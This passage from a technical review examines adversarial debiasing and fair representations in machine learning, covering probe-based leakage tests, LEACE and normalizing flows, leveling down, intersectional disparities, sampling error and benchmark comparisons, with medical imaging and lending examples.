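where *X* is the original record. Such a network gives each record a new, unique name. Somebody with a complete list of records and their new names could still look up everything the originals revealed.

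The researchers present this as an impossibility result for networks with activation functions such as the sigmoid, which never map two numbers to the same value. But a layer in such a network can still merge different inputs before it applies the sigmoid. The debiased model in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic example is a counterexample that is deterministic and uses a sigmoid. Its score hides the group by giving a person in group 0 with a reading of 0 the same value as a person in group 1 with a reading of 1.

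What the theorem does show is that a deterministic network removes information only by giving different people exactly the same numbers. Moving the groups closer together is not enough in theory, although Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that it can make the group harder to guess in practice. They list several exceptions to the theorem:

- ReLU, a common activation function, turns every negative number into zero and so merges some inputs.
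- Rounding also merges inputs, whether the developer adds it deliberately or the computer does it because it stores numbers with limited precision.
- Random noise makes the network no longer deterministic.

They then tested eight methods on six datasets, using automated machine learning to search many kinds of classifier and settings for the best probe. With a high enough weight on fairness, the probes performed close to chance on the four methods that used randomness or heavy rounding. On the other four, including an adversary with gradient reversal, they performed well above chance at many or all weights. On COMPAS, the adversarial method had the best trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates, but its representations still contained information about the protected attribute. Switching to ReLU did not consistently remove the information either.

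Parikh and colleagues tested a method that adds random noise to each X-ray's representation. Probes given a single noisy copy performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54, but the method failed when tested with repeated releases. Averaging 100 independently noisy copies makes the noise ten times smaller, so if a system produces a new copy on every request, someone can gradually recover the protected information by making repeated requests. Rounding avoids this problem because it gives the same result every time.

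### When a probe finds the wrong thing

A probe can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued that a probe learns to use whatever predicts the attribute, including features that are only correlated with it. They proved that a probe is likely to use these correlated features even when the representation contains others that identify the attribute perfectly.

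Suppose a hiring model's representation records years of experience, and men in the data have more experience on average. A probe for gender will use experience, so its success does not show that the model represents gender separately. A method that removes whatever the probe relies on may remove useful information about experience and still leave some information about gender. Adversarial training has the same weakness, because the adversary is also a classifier that uses any information that helps it predict gender.

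How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital that wants to stop recipients from inferring patients' race should care about every successful guess, whatever it relies on. A developer who wants to know whether a model uses gender to make decisions needs a different test, such as the one by Lohaus and colleagues.

When Elazar and Goldberg trained models on skewed data, they trained and tested the probes on balanced data. Otherwise, a probe could have predicted the protected attribute from the tweet's mood alone.

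### Methods that come with guarantees

Some methods guarantee a limit on how much protected information classifiers can recover, rather than relying on a particular adversary. The guarantees differ in which classifiers they cover and the assumptions they require.

LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, prevents linear classifiers from recovering protected information. It changes the representations only as much as needed to give every group the same average, and it calculates this change using a formula instead of training.

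If each number in the representation has the same average in both groups, no linear classifier can have a lower cross-entropy loss than one that ignores the representation and gives everyone the group's overall share as a probability. For the classifier that ignores the representation, the slope of the loss for each weight is minus the covariance between the corresponding number and group membership, which is zero when the averages are equal. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped) for linear classifiers, so a point with zero slope is the lowest point.

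LEACE does not stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering protected attributes. After Öztürk and colleagues applied it to face templates, a linear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, while a neural network's accuracy went from 95.8% to 96.0%. On chest X-rays, Parikh and colleagues could still recover sex after LEACE with an AUROC of 0.96. When they applied LEACE to nonlinear transformations of the representation, linear probes fell close to chance, but nonlinear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.91.

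Fair normalizing flows, the method behind Parikh and colleagues' tests on tabular data, can limit every possible classifier. A flow is a reversible transformation, so the developer can calculate how likely each transformed record is in each group. From these probabilities comes the total variation distance, *TV*, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any event. No classifier of any kind can then have a balanced accuracy above

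(1 + *TV*)/2

On the Adult data, Parikh and colleagues calculated a distance of 0.096 after outright removal, which caps balanced accuracy at 54.8%. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.58, which is consistent with that cap because the same distance allows an AUROC of up to 0.59. By McNamara and colleagues' bound, this distance also limits the gap in selection rates to 9.6 percentage points.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimated probabilities are, and accurate estimates are much harder to get for images than for a table with a few columns. When the researchers applied flows to chest X-rays, probes still recovered sex with an AUROC of about 0.6, a large improvement on the 0.95 with adversaries. The flows reduced diagnostic accuracy very little, but they did not remove the information completely. The original flow method also needs each person's group to transform their record.

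*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of a representation can survive if removal is perfect, meaning that I(*A*; *Z*) = 0. The answer is a ceiling:

I(*Z*; *X*) ≤ H(*X* | *A*)

The new representation can retain at most the information that distinguishes people within the same group. Suppose there are eight equally common representations, four found only among women and four only among men. Identifying one of the eight takes three bits, one of which is the person's sex. If we pair each of the women's representations with a different one of the men's and give both the same code, the four resulting codes reveal nothing about sex and keep the other two bits, the most the new representation can retain.

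When the representations are not equally common, the paper's method assigns some codes at random. Its proofs assume a finite set of representations, each occurring in only one group, and the guarantee requires knowing how common each one is. The ceiling also measures the amount of information, not its usefulness. Pairing a qualified woman's representation with an unqualified man's would still retain two bits, but an employer could no longer tell the two apart.

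### A test protocol

The failures above suggest the following procedure for a developer who wants to test a debiased model:

1. Freeze the model and test exactly what other people will receive, whether that is a score, a hidden layer or an average. If the system adds noise, give the probes several releases for each person.
2. Train the probes on people whose records played no part in training the model, and test them on others. Keep all of one person's records on the same side of the split. Where possible, use data from the place where the system will run.
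3. Use several families of probe and report the strongest. Parikh and colleagues used logistic regression, gradient-boosted decision trees and three neural networks of different depths on their tabular data. Nearest-neighbor classifiers can find local patterns that these miss.
4. Rescale the inputs, give the groups equal weight and tune each probe on separate validation data. Check that it can recover the attribute from the model before debiasing, and that it scores at chance when the group labels are shuffled.
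5. Run the probes on everyone together and then separately within each outcome class.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for every result, and decide in advance how high its upper end may be.
7. Report the model's accuracy at its main task next to the leakage.

The two sets of probes in step 5 measure different things, as the loan example shows. The second lender approved 30% of each group, so a probe given only those decisions has an AUROC of 0.50 for group membership. But among people who would repay, the lender approved 56% of group 1 and 90% of group 2, and the same kind of probe has an AUROC of 0.67. Conversely, a representation that records only whether a person will repay gives an AUROC of 0.65 for everyone together, because the groups repay at different rates, and 0.50 within each outcome class.

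A developer aiming for demographic parity should therefore check probes run on everyone, while one aiming for equalized odds should check probes run within each outcome class. On the Adult data, after outright removal, probes scored 0.58 on everyone and 0.85 within outcome classes.

Confidence intervals matter because a small test can easily miss leakage. With 100 people from each group, a probe that scores 0.50 has a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 0.58. Lowering the upper end to 0.55 takes about 260 people from each group, and a test within each outcome class needs that many from each group in every class. If some people have several records, the developer should resample people instead of records when calculating the interval, as Liu and colleagues did with patients.

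Running many probes also makes it more likely that at least one interval will be wrong by chance. The Bonferroni correction compensates by widening each interval according to the number of comparisons. Parikh and colleagues applied it when they probed their X-ray models' scores within each outcome class, and required the upper end of each AUROC interval to be at most 0.55. After removal with flows, the probes' AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.52 for both conditions. The three edema models passed, with upper ends of 0.540 to 0.545, and the three cardiomegaly models failed, with 0.557 to 0.559. The estimates were nearly identical, so the failures reflect greater uncertainty more than greater leakage. Cardiomegaly was the rarer condition, which may explain its wider intervals.

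Tests for leakage should also report accuracy at the main task, because destroying a representation also removes the protected attribute. Öztürk and colleagues tested one earlier method that brought gender leakage close to chance but recognized fewer than 0.1% of genuine matches. They also recommend comparing each debiasing method with plain compression that uses no group labels, since a method that does no better has gained nothing from the labels. Compression that kept only the 22 most important dimensions of each face template cut gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4% and still recognized 82.3% of genuine matches.

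If a representation fails the test, the developer may still be able to share the scores. In a comparison of 51 settings on the edema task, Parikh and colleagues tried releasing only an adjusted score, computed without the patient's sex. Probes predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.51, even after repeated releases, and the AUROC for edema fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. This was a single training run. The adjustment also left the underlying image model unchanged, so a hospital using this approach would have to keep the model's internal numbers private.

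## Checking each group's results, on new data too

A model can pass every probe and still serve people badly. Patients and loan applicants care how often the model is wrong about people like them, and neither a probe nor a fairness gap measures that. These error rates can also change when the model is used at another hospital or bank branch.

### What a gap hides

Suppose a system looks for patients at risk of lung cancer. It identifies 60% of the Black patients who will develop the disease and 80% of the White patients who will. The table shows four possible corrections.

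| | Black patients identified | White patients identified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Correction A | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Correction B | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Correction C | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Correction D | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Correction A finds more cancers, while C only misses more and D misses more in both groups. All four would look perfect in a report that gives only the gap between the groups. Overall accuracy would not reliably distinguish them either, because most patients never develop lung cancer.

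In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that fairness reports usually give only the difference between two groups' rates, so readers can't tell who gained and who lost. When the researchers ran introductory examples from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, the corrections narrowed gaps by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's.

A developer should report each group's true positive rate, false positive rate and precision before and after debiasing, along with the number of people behind each figure. In Zhang and colleagues' Adult experiment, the gap in true positive rates closed because the model missed more high-earning men, which readers can see only from these figures.

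### Image models that got worse for both groups

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that results like correction D are common in image models. They trained networks to recognize features such as eyeglasses in the CelebA photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. They then tested seven existing fairness methods, including an adversarial one. On average over 13 features, every method lowered accuracy even for the group that the original network served worse. All but one also lowered true positive rates, the measure on which the methods are supposed to improve fairness.

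Their explanation is that a large image network can learn to classify its training photographs almost perfectly. Its error rates there are then close to zero for both men and women, so equalized odds already holds and a fairness penalty has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new photographs, because what the network learned carries over better to one group than the other.

In the usual breakdown, a model's expected error comes from noise in the labels, from bias (patterns the model can't represent) and from variance (how much its answers depend on which examples it happened to train on). For a large network on a dataset with one label per photograph, the first two are near zero, which leaves

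fairness gap ≈ |*V*₁ − *V*₂|

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two groups' variance terms. Training data alone can't reveal this difference. A method can still shrink the gap by making the network worse in general, since a network that guesses at random has no gap at all. The same reasoning applies to an equalized-odds adversary. If the predictor's scores on the training photographs nearly match the true labels, they tell the adversary almost nothing that the labels do not.

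Zietlow and colleagues propose more varied training data as a remedy. They generated synthetic photographs by blending real ones that share a feature, and added them mainly for whichever group the network currently performed worst on. The table gives averages over 32 features. The first two rows compare men and women for networks trained on 10,000 photographs. The last two rows are for networks trained on about 160,000, and also split each sex by whether the photograph really shows the feature.

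| Groups and training | Overall accuracy | Worst-served group's accuracy | Gap in true positive rates between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, ordinary training | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| Two groups, synthetic photographs | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| Four groups, ordinary training | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| Four groups, synthetic photographs | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

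With two groups, the worst-served group gained slightly but the gap widened, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the improvement. With four groups, the worst-served group gained more than 6 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error rate for the worst-served group and collecting more real data about that group. They warn against relying only on the lowest true positive rate among the groups, because a model that labels every case positive would score 100%. Their argument applies only to criteria that a perfect predictor satisfies, which excludes demographic parity when base rates differ between groups.

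### When a loss can be justified

Leveling down is an old problem in moral philosophy. Abolishing public housing would end any inequality in who gets it, but would leave the tenants homeless. Someone who valued only equality would have to call this an improvement. Few philosophers hold that view, but Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness researchers have adopted it by accident, because they measure only equality.

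They trace the problem to developers choosing the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness criterion. The decisions that can be changed with the least loss of accuracy are those the model is least sure about, and both groups have some. Changing a few in the worse-served group's favor and a few against the other group closes the gap with less loss of accuracy than raising the worse-served group all the way. In cancer screening, that means telling some White patients who are at risk that they are not.

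They object first that such harm is avoidable and, in medicine, serious. They also argue that causing it shows too little concern for the people affected, can stigmatize the group the correction was meant to help, and misses a chance to deal with the causes of the disparity, such as poor data or unequal access to care.

The main reply is that when a favored group loses something, another group often gains it. If a hospital can offer 100 scans a week, giving ten more to Black patients leaves ten fewer for White patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues exclude such cases from their criticism, which covers only losses that don't help the worse-served group. A favored group may also lose something it had no claim to, such as promotions that biased managers gave to weaker candidates.

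Others defend equality for its effects. Hardt and colleagues, for example, argue that shared errors give a lender a reason to collect better data. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such benefits could in principle justify leveling down, but find that fairness researchers don't collect evidence that they occur. The defense is strongest for scarce goods such as jobs and scans, and weakest for a diagnosis, which one patient can receive without taking it from another.

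When debiasing worsens the favored group's results, a developer can often check whether that loss was necessary by asking if the group could have its old results back while the other group keeps its new ones. A lender with a separate cutoff for each group can restore the favored group's old cutoff. Where the law forbids group cutoffs, one model has to serve everyone, and it may be impossible to improve one group's results without worsening the other's.

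Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with a minimum rate for every group. With a floor of 70%, the screening system would identify 70% of the Black patients at risk and still 80% of the White ones. No cancer would be missed just to make the rates equal, though there would probably be more false alarms. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) also proposes a minimum for every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a separate floor for each group, based on how that group would fare without any fairness requirement. That would rule out leveling down but would often leave some inequality.

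### Groups defined by two attributes at once

Reporting results separately by sex and by race can still miss the people a model treats worst. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and all of them would repay. The table shows how many the lender approves.

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 230 of 400 | 170 of 400 | 400 of 800 |
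| Everyone | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |

The lender approves half of the women, half of the men, half of the Black applicants and half of the White applicants, but only 20% of the Black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), by Michael Kearns and others, calls this problem "fairness gerrymandering," after the practice of drawing election districts to favor one party.

If one adversary guessed sex from the lender's decisions and another guessed race, neither would do better than chance. A single adversary guessing among the four combinations of sex and race would detect the disparity, because Black women make up 4% of approved applicants and 16% of rejected ones. Access to the decisions lowers this adversary's best possible loss from 1.19 to 1.15.

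Listing every group in advance becomes impractical as attributes are added. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups, many of them tiny. Kearns and colleagues therefore search for badly treated groups instead. They proved that this search is essentially as hard as a standard learning problem, finding a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions better than chance. In the example, the rule "rejected if a Black woman, otherwise approved" is right for 560 of the 1,000 applicants, compared with 500 for guessing.

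No efficient method solves that problem in every case, but ordinary machine-learning software often does well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used such software in a game that resembles adversarial debiasing. An auditor looks for the group with the worst violation, and a learner adjusts the classifier to fix it. The result is a mixture of classifiers, and the system picks one at random for each decision.

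According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 study found that common methods, including adversarial debiasing, often met their fairness criterion for each attribute separately but left large disparities between groups defined by combinations of attributes. Developers should at least report results for every combination of recorded attributes with enough people in it.

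### Differences due to chance

Small groups are also the hardest to measure. Suppose a model truly identifies 60% of the people with the outcome in both groups, and the test data includes 1,000 such people from group 1 and 50 from group 2. The standard error of the measured gap is

√(0.6 × 0.4/1,000 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.071

The test would therefore show a gap of more than 5 percentage points almost half the time, even though the true gap is zero. Doubling the number of people from group 2 cuts the standard error to 0.051, while doubling the number from group 1 hardly changes it.

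In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020) examined how much this matters in practice. They ran nine experiments, each on a different dataset, and split the data into training and test sets in 100 ways. Each time, they trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and applied three corrections. The first gave some training examples more weight, the second was Hardt and colleagues' adjustment for equalized odds, and the third was a more general adjustment of the same kind.

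In four of the nine experiments, no method achieved full equality on the test data. In nearly all of them, the results varied widely, and on many splits they were less fair after debiasing than before. A developer who tested only one split could have concluded that a method worked or that it did harm, depending on the split. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times that in accuracy.

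The researchers also derived a formula for the variance of a training goal that combines accuracy and fairness. One term is proportional to the square of the weight on fairness divided by a group's share of the population, so increasing that weight makes the result less predictable, especially for a rare group. In 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method, a partial correction produced a fairer model on new data than a full one.

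None of the three methods was adversarial, and the researchers left the random forests at their default settings. Some of the failures also have a simpler cause. On the Adult data, for example, the researchers judged the equalized-odds adjustment by whether it equalized precision, which it does not aim to do. But the sampling problem affects any method, and adversarial training adds more variation between runs.

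### Why no representation is fair for every population

More data from the same population reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the model is later used on different people. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved that no useful representation can guarantee fairness in every setting where other people use it.

The proof for demographic parity is short. Any useful representation allows a rule that approves some people and rejects others. Any such rule must approve at least one person in one group and reject at least one person in the other. At a bank branch where every applicant resembles the person from their own group, the rule would violate demographic parity by approving everyone from the first group and no one from the second.

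Earlier researchers, including those who developed adversarial methods, reported fair representations because they tested them on the same population they had trained them on. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a representation built from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, which a branch then uses for 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. Parity fails if the kinds of people within a group change, for example if the branch is next to a hospital and many of its applicants from one group are doctors. The change in group sizes alone would not break parity, since selection rates don't depend on group size.

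Equalized odds fails in a similar way. Almost any imperfect rule would be right about one group and wrong about the other in some possible population.

Lechner and colleagues also considered a single population and two outcomes, such as whether people repay loans (*R*) and whether they do good work (*W*). Suppose a representation allows perfect predictions of both. An employer could then hire people according to *R*, and a lender could approve them according to *W*. If the representation guarantees equalized odds for every possible use, both of these rules must satisfy it. Given *W*, then, *R* must reveal nothing more about a person's group *A*, and the same must hold the other way around:

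P(*A* | *R*, *W*) = P(*A* | *W*) = P(*A* | *R*)

The second expression depends only on *W* and the third only on *R*. If every combination of *R* and *W* occurs, the two expressions can be equal in every case only if both are constant. Each outcome must then be independent of the group, so its base rate must be the same in every group. If either outcome's base rate differs between groups, no representation can provide both the guarantee and the perfect predictions.

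Adding data can also undo a fairness guarantee. Suppose a representation contains one random digit, 0 or 1, for each person, and a buyer already has another digit for each person. The two digits always match in group 1 and always differ in group 2. Neither digit alone helps predict a person's group, but comparing the two identifies it every time. Lechner and colleagues proved that such combinations exist, so nobody can certify a single column of data as fair without knowing what data others will combine it with.

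These are worst cases, and real bank branches rarely differ that much. The proofs rule out a representation that a regulator could approve once and never test again, but guarantees against particular changes are still possible, such as the one Parikh and colleagues describe for changes in base rates.

### Chest X-ray models at other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested how fair models remain on real data from different populations. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or to report that an X-ray showed no problem. The protected attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. The new data came from five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

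Two of their six training methods, DANN and CDANN, were adversarial. DANN uses Ganin's approach to remove group information outright, while CDANN removes it within each outcome class. The researchers compared groups by the more dangerous error, which is missing a condition or calling a sick patient healthy.

Fairness methods worked well on the Boston data. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had an error gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. DANN and some other methods could close this gap while keeping AUROC similar. However, among models for identifying patients with no problem, those with smaller error gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps.

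Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate at the other hospitals, but a model's fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute examined, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones at the other hospitals. In three more, the relationship between gaps in Boston and elsewhere was positive but weak.

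For example, one ordinary model was trained on California X-rays to identify patients who had no problem. On those X-rays, it called sick women and sick men healthy at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. On the Boston X-rays, this error became 3.9 points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

More encouragingly, DANN, an adversarial method, had the smallest average gap of the six methods on outside data, across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. When only Boston data was available, choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, make these findings look more certain than they are, because they appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 results,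 many of which share hospitals and patients.

Parikh and colleagues challenged this line of research in 2026. They suspect that removing group information helped in earlier studies because the removal was incomplete. Light pressure may discourage a model from using sex or age as a shortcut, while complete removal would also discard medical evidence. In their own tests on X-rays for fluid in the lungs, flows removed only part of the information about sex. Outright removal cut the gap in error rates from 0.10 to 0.05 but widened the gap in precision from 0.08 to 0.16. Removal within each outcome class cut the gap in error rates to 0.02 and widened the gap in precision to 0.13.

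Those tests used X-rays from a single collection, so they don't show whether the improvement would persist on X-rays from elsewhere. In theory, removal within each outcome class should transfer better when base rates change, but CDANN, which works this way, did worse than DANN in the 2024 study. The hospitals in that study also differed in the images themselves, and the theory doesn't cover such changes. On the present evidence, partial removal is reasonable to try, but a hospital still needs to test the result on its own patients.

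Testing on new data is useful for checking accuracy as well as fairness. The 2025 review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that some models' specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) fell by as much as 24% at outside hospitals. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require outside testing for clinical AI, and they recommend monitoring each group's results for as long as a model is in use.

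### COVID-19 screening in four UK hospital trusts

In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) used adversarial debiasing on a model that screens emergency patients for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They trained the model on data from patients at Oxford's hospitals. The adversary received the predictor's score and the patient's true COVID-19 status, and predicted the patient's ethnicity from seven categories, including "not stated".

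The predictor minimized

*L*ₚ + *L*ₚ/*L*ₐ − α*L*ₐ

where *L*ₚ is its own loss and *L*ₐ is the adversary's. The middle term is the researchers' addition. It is large when the adversary guesses well, which gives the predictor an extra push toward hiding ethnicity early in training, and it shrinks as the adversary gets worse.

They tested the model on 72,223 later or outside patients. The table compares the model's results with those of an ordinary network. The spread is the standard deviation of a rate across the ethnic categories, in percentage points, so zero would mean equal rates.

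| Hospital trust | Infected patients | Spread in true positive rates, ordinary / adversarial | Spread in false positive rates, ordinary / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 2,012 | 3.87 / 2.24 | 5.74 / 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 2,005 | 4.90 / 4.80 | 3.61 / 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 439 | 9.85 / 9.75 | 5.10 / 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 144 | 9.64 / 9.54 | 10.39 / 9.70 |

Adversarial training cut the spread in true positive rates by 42% at Oxford, but by only 0.1 points, or 1% to 2%, at each of the other trusts. False positive rates improved noticeably in Birmingham but not at all in Portsmouth. AUROC never fell by more than 0.01.

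Jenny Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training clearly made the model fairer, but for detecting infected patients, their evidence is convincing only at Oxford, where the model was trained. Even there, the published spreads between groups have no confidence intervals. The main results also omit each ethnic group's rates, so they don't show whether detection improved for the worst-served group or got worse for the others.

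In a second experiment, the protected attribute was the hospital trust. The researchers trained on patients from all four trusts, and the spread in true positive rates between trusts fell from 2.00 to 1.73 points. But the test patients came from the same four trusts, so this doesn't show how the model would perform at a fifth. In *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (2023), the group also applied reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, to the same task. They report that adversarial training needs much less computation.

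The small number of patients in some groups limits what either method can learn. Only 25 of the 701 infected patients in the Oxford training data were Black, so an equalized-odds adversary had very little data on how well the model detected COVID-19 in Black patients.

Testing is just as difficult. If the true positive rate for Black patients is about 85%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 200 infected Black patients. At the infection rate in Oxford's second wave, a trust would need to test about 2,200 Black patients to find that many. The four trusts' test data included 986 Black patients in total.

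## Comparing adversarial debiasing with simpler methods

Most of the experiments so far compared using an adversary with making no correction. A developer also needs to know whether a simpler method would have worked as well, because an adversary adds a second model, unstable training and a long search for good settings.

In 2018 Christina Wadsworth, Francesca Vera and Chris Piech trained a neural network to predict which defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend, alongside an adversary trained to predict the defendants' race from the network's output. The network was more accurate than the COMPAS scores and came closer to both demographic parity and equalized odds. But it was also a new model trained on local data, so comparing it with COMPAS can't separate the effect of the adversary from the effect of the new model, or show whether a simpler correction would have worked as well.

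### Reweighing and direct penalties

Reweighing changes how much each training example counts and leaves the rest of training alone. According to a survey cited in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), it is one of the three most widely adopted corrections, along with adversarial debiasing and adjusting a finished model for equalized odds. Each person's weight depends on their group *A* and outcome *Y*:

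weight = P(*A*) × P(*Y*) / P(*A*, *Y*)

The numerator is how common that combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it really is. In the loan example, 35% of all 2,000 applicants would repay, so the weights are:

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, would repay | 500 | 1.3 × 0.54 = 0.70 | 350 |
| Group 1, would default | 500 | 1.30 | 650 |
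| Group 2, would repay | 200 | 1.75 | 350 |
| Group 2, would default | 800 | 0.81 | 650 |

In group 1, equal numbers of people would repay and default, so the weights give the group the overall ratio of 35 to 65, or 0.54. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 35%, so the predictor gains nothing from guessing a person's group and using that group's base rate. But reweighing doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. If people in group 2 have shorter credit histories, for example, a model that gives higher scores for long histories will still score group 2 lower. Basic reweighing also has no setting that a developer can increase to shrink the remaining gap when it is too large.

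A direct penalty adds a measure of unfairness to the predictor's loss, such as λ times the difference between the groups' average scores. If the averages are 0.45 and 0.24 and λ is 1, the penalty is 0.21. Wan and colleagues note that such methods are easy to implement because they need only small changes to the training objective.

This penalty compares only averages. A more thorough one, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), compares people in pairs and measures whether those with similar scores tend to belong to the same group. It would detect the difference in the earlier example, where both groups averaged 0.5 but had no scores in common. With a suitable measure of similarity and enough data, it can detect any kind of dependence, as an adversary is meant to, without a second model.

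### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison tests every method on the same data, prepared and split in the same way. In the *FFB* benchmark, Han and colleagues found that published accuracies on the Adult data differed by as much as 17 percentage points between papers. A difference that large can hide any effect of debiasing, so a developer can't just copy a competing method's result from another paper.

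A fair comparison also requires tuning each method equally. A researcher who tries 100 settings for a new method and one for the old method will usually find the new one better. The ordinary model also needs tuning, since improving it may reduce disparities without any debiasing.

The comparison should then plot each method's accuracy against its fairness gap as a curve. If one method gives 83% accuracy with an 8-point gap and another gives 80% with a 3-point gap, neither is clearly better. Running both at many debiasing strengths shows which is more accurate at the same gap.

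Randomly replacing some of a model's decisions with a fixed answer provides a simple baseline for debiasing methods. On the Adult test set, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model was 86.0% accurate, while marking nobody as a high earner is 76.4% accurate. Replacing a random half of the model's decisions with "not a high earner" would therefore halve every gap in selection and error rates and lower accuracy by 4.8 points. Any serious method should lose less accuracy for the same reduction in the gaps. Zhang and colleagues' adversary cut the gap in true positive rates from 8.2 points to 1.1 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, whereas random replacement would have lowered accuracy by 8.3 points for the same reduction.

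Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identified two further mistakes in earlier comparisons: researchers compared methods that enforced fairness to different degrees, and methods built on different underlying models. Cruz and Hardt's solution, unprocessing, removes a model's fairness correction by choosing the cutoff for each group that gives the fewest errors.

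Suppose uncorrected decision trees are 82% accurate with a 20-point gap in error rates, and an adversarially trained network is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap. If unprocessing raises the network's accuracy only to 81%, its scores are less informative than the trees'. The developer can then adjust the trees' cutoffs until their gap is also 5 points. If the trees are then 80.5% accurate, they are the better choice, although the original figures made the network look like a reasonable compromise.

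### Benchmarks on tabular data

The *FFB* benchmark covers methods that act during training, so it includes penalties and adversaries but not reweighing. Han and colleagues used 14 datasets for their main tests, ten of tables and four of photographs. HSIC gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness, particularly on tables, but did less well on photographs. Adversarial debiasing gave scattered results, with no consistent trade-off between the two. LAFTR, which puts its adversary on the representation, had the steadiest fairness results during training, so adversarial methods are not all equally unstable.

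They also found that some popular datasets are poor tests of fairness because ordinary models are barely unfair on them. On one large census dataset, the gap in selection rates by race was 1.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.2 between runs, so a debiasing method can do little there except add noise.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records per task. The protected attribute in the census tasks was race, and the goal was equalized odds. They tested 20 combinations of model and correction, with 50 randomly chosen settings for each. In every test, the most accurate model, once its cutoffs were adjusted for each group, matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

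They did not test adversarial debiasing, so the study is only indirect evidence against it. But Hardt and colleagues' proof about adjusting near-optimal scores applies to any rival method, so an adversary would have little room to do better. The most accurate model in all five census tasks used boosted trees, which are decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones. Standard adversarial debiasing can't train such trees because it needs a model with usable gradients, so on tabular data it often starts with a less accurate model. Eberhard and colleagues' adjuster avoids this problem because it works on finished models.

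A US employer that can't legally use group cutoffs has to choose among the other methods. When Cruz and Hardt tested these, two methods that enforced fairness during training gave the best trade-offs, though one took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. The two methods that altered the data before training did poorly, but neither was reweighing.

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, tested fewer models on far more datasets. They combined 44 tables with different protected attributes to make 136 test cases, then trained seven corrections and an ordinary logistic regression on five random splits of each case, for a total of 5,440 models. Adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but its gains in fairness often came with large losses in performance. No method was consistently best, and many corrections changed the results by 0.01 or less.

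Simson and colleagues measured something different from *FFB*, so their seemingly better result for adversaries is not directly comparable. The number of models they trained leaves room for only one setting per method on each split, so they compared single points instead of curves. A method that enforces fairness strongly will rank well on fairness in such a test, however much accuracy it loses. They present their results as illustrations of what their collection of datasets can do, not as a definitive benchmark.

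They also trained models to predict from a dataset's properties how well each correction would work. Across all the methods, results depended on how easily the other columns revealed the protected attribute. Adversarial debiasing depended less on this and more on features such as the share of yes-or-no columns. A developer would find it hard to guess from such features whether an adversary will help.

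### Benchmarks on images

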